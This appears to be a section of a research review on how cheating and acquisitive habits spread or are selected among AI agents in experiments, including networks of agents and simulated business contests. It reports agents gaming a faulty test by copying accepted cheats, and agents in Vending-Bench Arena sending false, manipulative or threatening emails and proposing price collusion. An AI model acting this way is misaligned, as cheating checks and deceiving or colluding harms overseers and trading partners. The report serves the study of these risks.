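Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the record still showed how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats cheated anyway. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

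Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. When the planted honest agents warned others about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

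This imitation was much faster than most of the selection discussed so far. The ratio of cheats to honest agents grew by about half each round. If cheats started as 1% of agents and the ratio kept growing at that rate, they would be in the majority after about 12 rounds, compared with 460 periods for the reinvesting agents in the first example.

But when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In the smaller experiments, whether cheating carried over depended on what agents remembered. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

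An acquisitive habit might spread in the same way among laptop agents that can see one another's deals, then disappear when owners restart them without their memories. If owners copy the memories along with the prompts, selection could act on a habit that began through imitation. Vaid's experiments did not test this, because the agents had no money and could acquire nothing except a passing result.

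### Running competing shops

Agents hold capital in simulated businesses. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test in which a model runs a single vending machine, notes that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources is useful in business but also necessary in many scenarios where AI becomes dangerous. Many models still have difficulty running such businesses. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent manages 20 machines and pays for each visit to restock them, four of five models did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules.

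Vending-Bench Arena, a later version of the first test, has several agents compete for the same customers. Each begins with $500, pays $2 a day to operate, and must close if it misses this payment ten days in a row. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 simulated years of business. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. False claims were the most common. In one proposal to collude, Claude Opus 4.6 asked a rival to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

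Agents were instructed to run their businesses profitably, but the instructions neither encouraged nor forbade such conduct. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had sent one first, and 1.58 times as high if the sender was low on stock. Models that made more money running a business alone were no more likely to send misaligned emails to competitors. This counts against the idea that better traders are generally more dishonest, although it doesn't show whether a particular lie made its sender richer.

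*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a larger contest, shows in more detail what successful agents do. Eight companies, each starting with $500,000 in cash, competed in one market for 500 simulated days. Every week, the agents running them set prices and decided how much to spend on stock, advertising, research and production capacity. The main evaluation covered 27 markets, with one of eight language models or a fixed set of rules running each company.

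Of the 216 companies, 145 finished with a loss and 16 went bankrupt. GPT-6 Astra came first with an average gain of about $117,000, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max with $8,000. The fixed rules lost $47,000 on average but did better than the other five models. Doubao Seed 1.8 came last, losing $435,000 on average and going bankrupt in more than a third of its runs.

The two most successful models, Astra and Sol, used different approaches. Astra repeatedly cut excess stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on advertising and capacity, sold more, then shrank its business when demand weakened. Both avoided holding resources they couldn't use, much as the models of market selection would predict. The scoring also encouraged this, because it counted cash and the resale value of leftover stock at the end, but not remaining capacity.

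The two models had very different effects on their rivals. Yan and colleagues reran markets with the fixed rules in place of one model while keeping the other seven the same. On average, the results were:

| | Gain over fixed rules | Effect on each rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$32,000 |

Compared with the fixed rules, Astra therefore gained about $66,000 relative to the average rival, while Sol gained about $163,000. Sol's approach would increase its share of wealth faster in such a market, even though Astra made more money overall. This resembles Schaffer's result that a firm can get ahead by hurting its competitors, except that Sol also made itself better off. The averages come from only three matched markets for each model, and Sol's effect on the market's total returns was positive in one and negative in two.

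In both contests, the agents changed their decisions as they learned about their markets, but no owner copied the winners or replaced the losers. The contests measured how much profit the agents made but did not test whether the more acquisitive agents would spread. *CEO Arena* also gave companies no way to pay profits to their owners, so the companies, unlike the laptop agents, could not differ in how much they kept.

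### When the richest agents reproduce

Of these experiments, *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing selection for accumulation. It uses a market of agents to solve problems in fields such as mathematics and finance. At each step, agents that recognise something they can do enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and receives any reward the step earns.

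Suppose a planner bids 3 for the first step and pays it to the system. An executor bids 5 for the next step, pays that to the planner and solves the problem for a reward of 8. The planner makes a profit of 2 and the executor 3, so agents that prepare the solution earn money as well as the one that finishes it.

All agents also pay rent, and those with negative wealth leave the market. Qi and colleagues periodically create new agents, some by varying the prompts of the richest agents and others by correcting the prompts of agents that failed. Wealth therefore leads directly to more descendants, unlike in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

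Selection made the population more capable. On a set of math problems, agents based on Llama-3.1-8B and limited to short answers went from 16% correct to 57% in the best run. The average across runs was 44%, below the 52% that the same model scored without that limit. In the financial test, the average score was 52.5%, but it fell to 33.5% when the researchers stopped producing variants of rich agents.

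Access to more resources did not guarantee success. Qi and colleagues added an agent that could use every tool in the financial test, while the others could use only one each. Its population grew briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one, whereas some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents.

But the agents could not choose how much of their wealth to keep. Their bids stayed fixed after they entered the market, they all paid the same rent, and they could not buy computing power or pay an owner. The experiment showed that the market selected agents that earned more, but it could not show whether the market would favor agents that hoarded their earnings over agents that gave them away.

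A direct test would give agents different payout rules, let retained money earn a return, and copy the rules along with the prompts. Researchers already have some of the tools for this. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which 100 agents trade for 26 simulated weeks and a ledger records every payment.

Even 26 weeks might be too short if the acquisitive type started out rare. With a growth advantage of three percentage points a week, its share of the wealth would rise from 1% to only about 2%. If it started with half the wealth, it would reach 69%, a change large enough to detect if the researchers ran enough separate markets.
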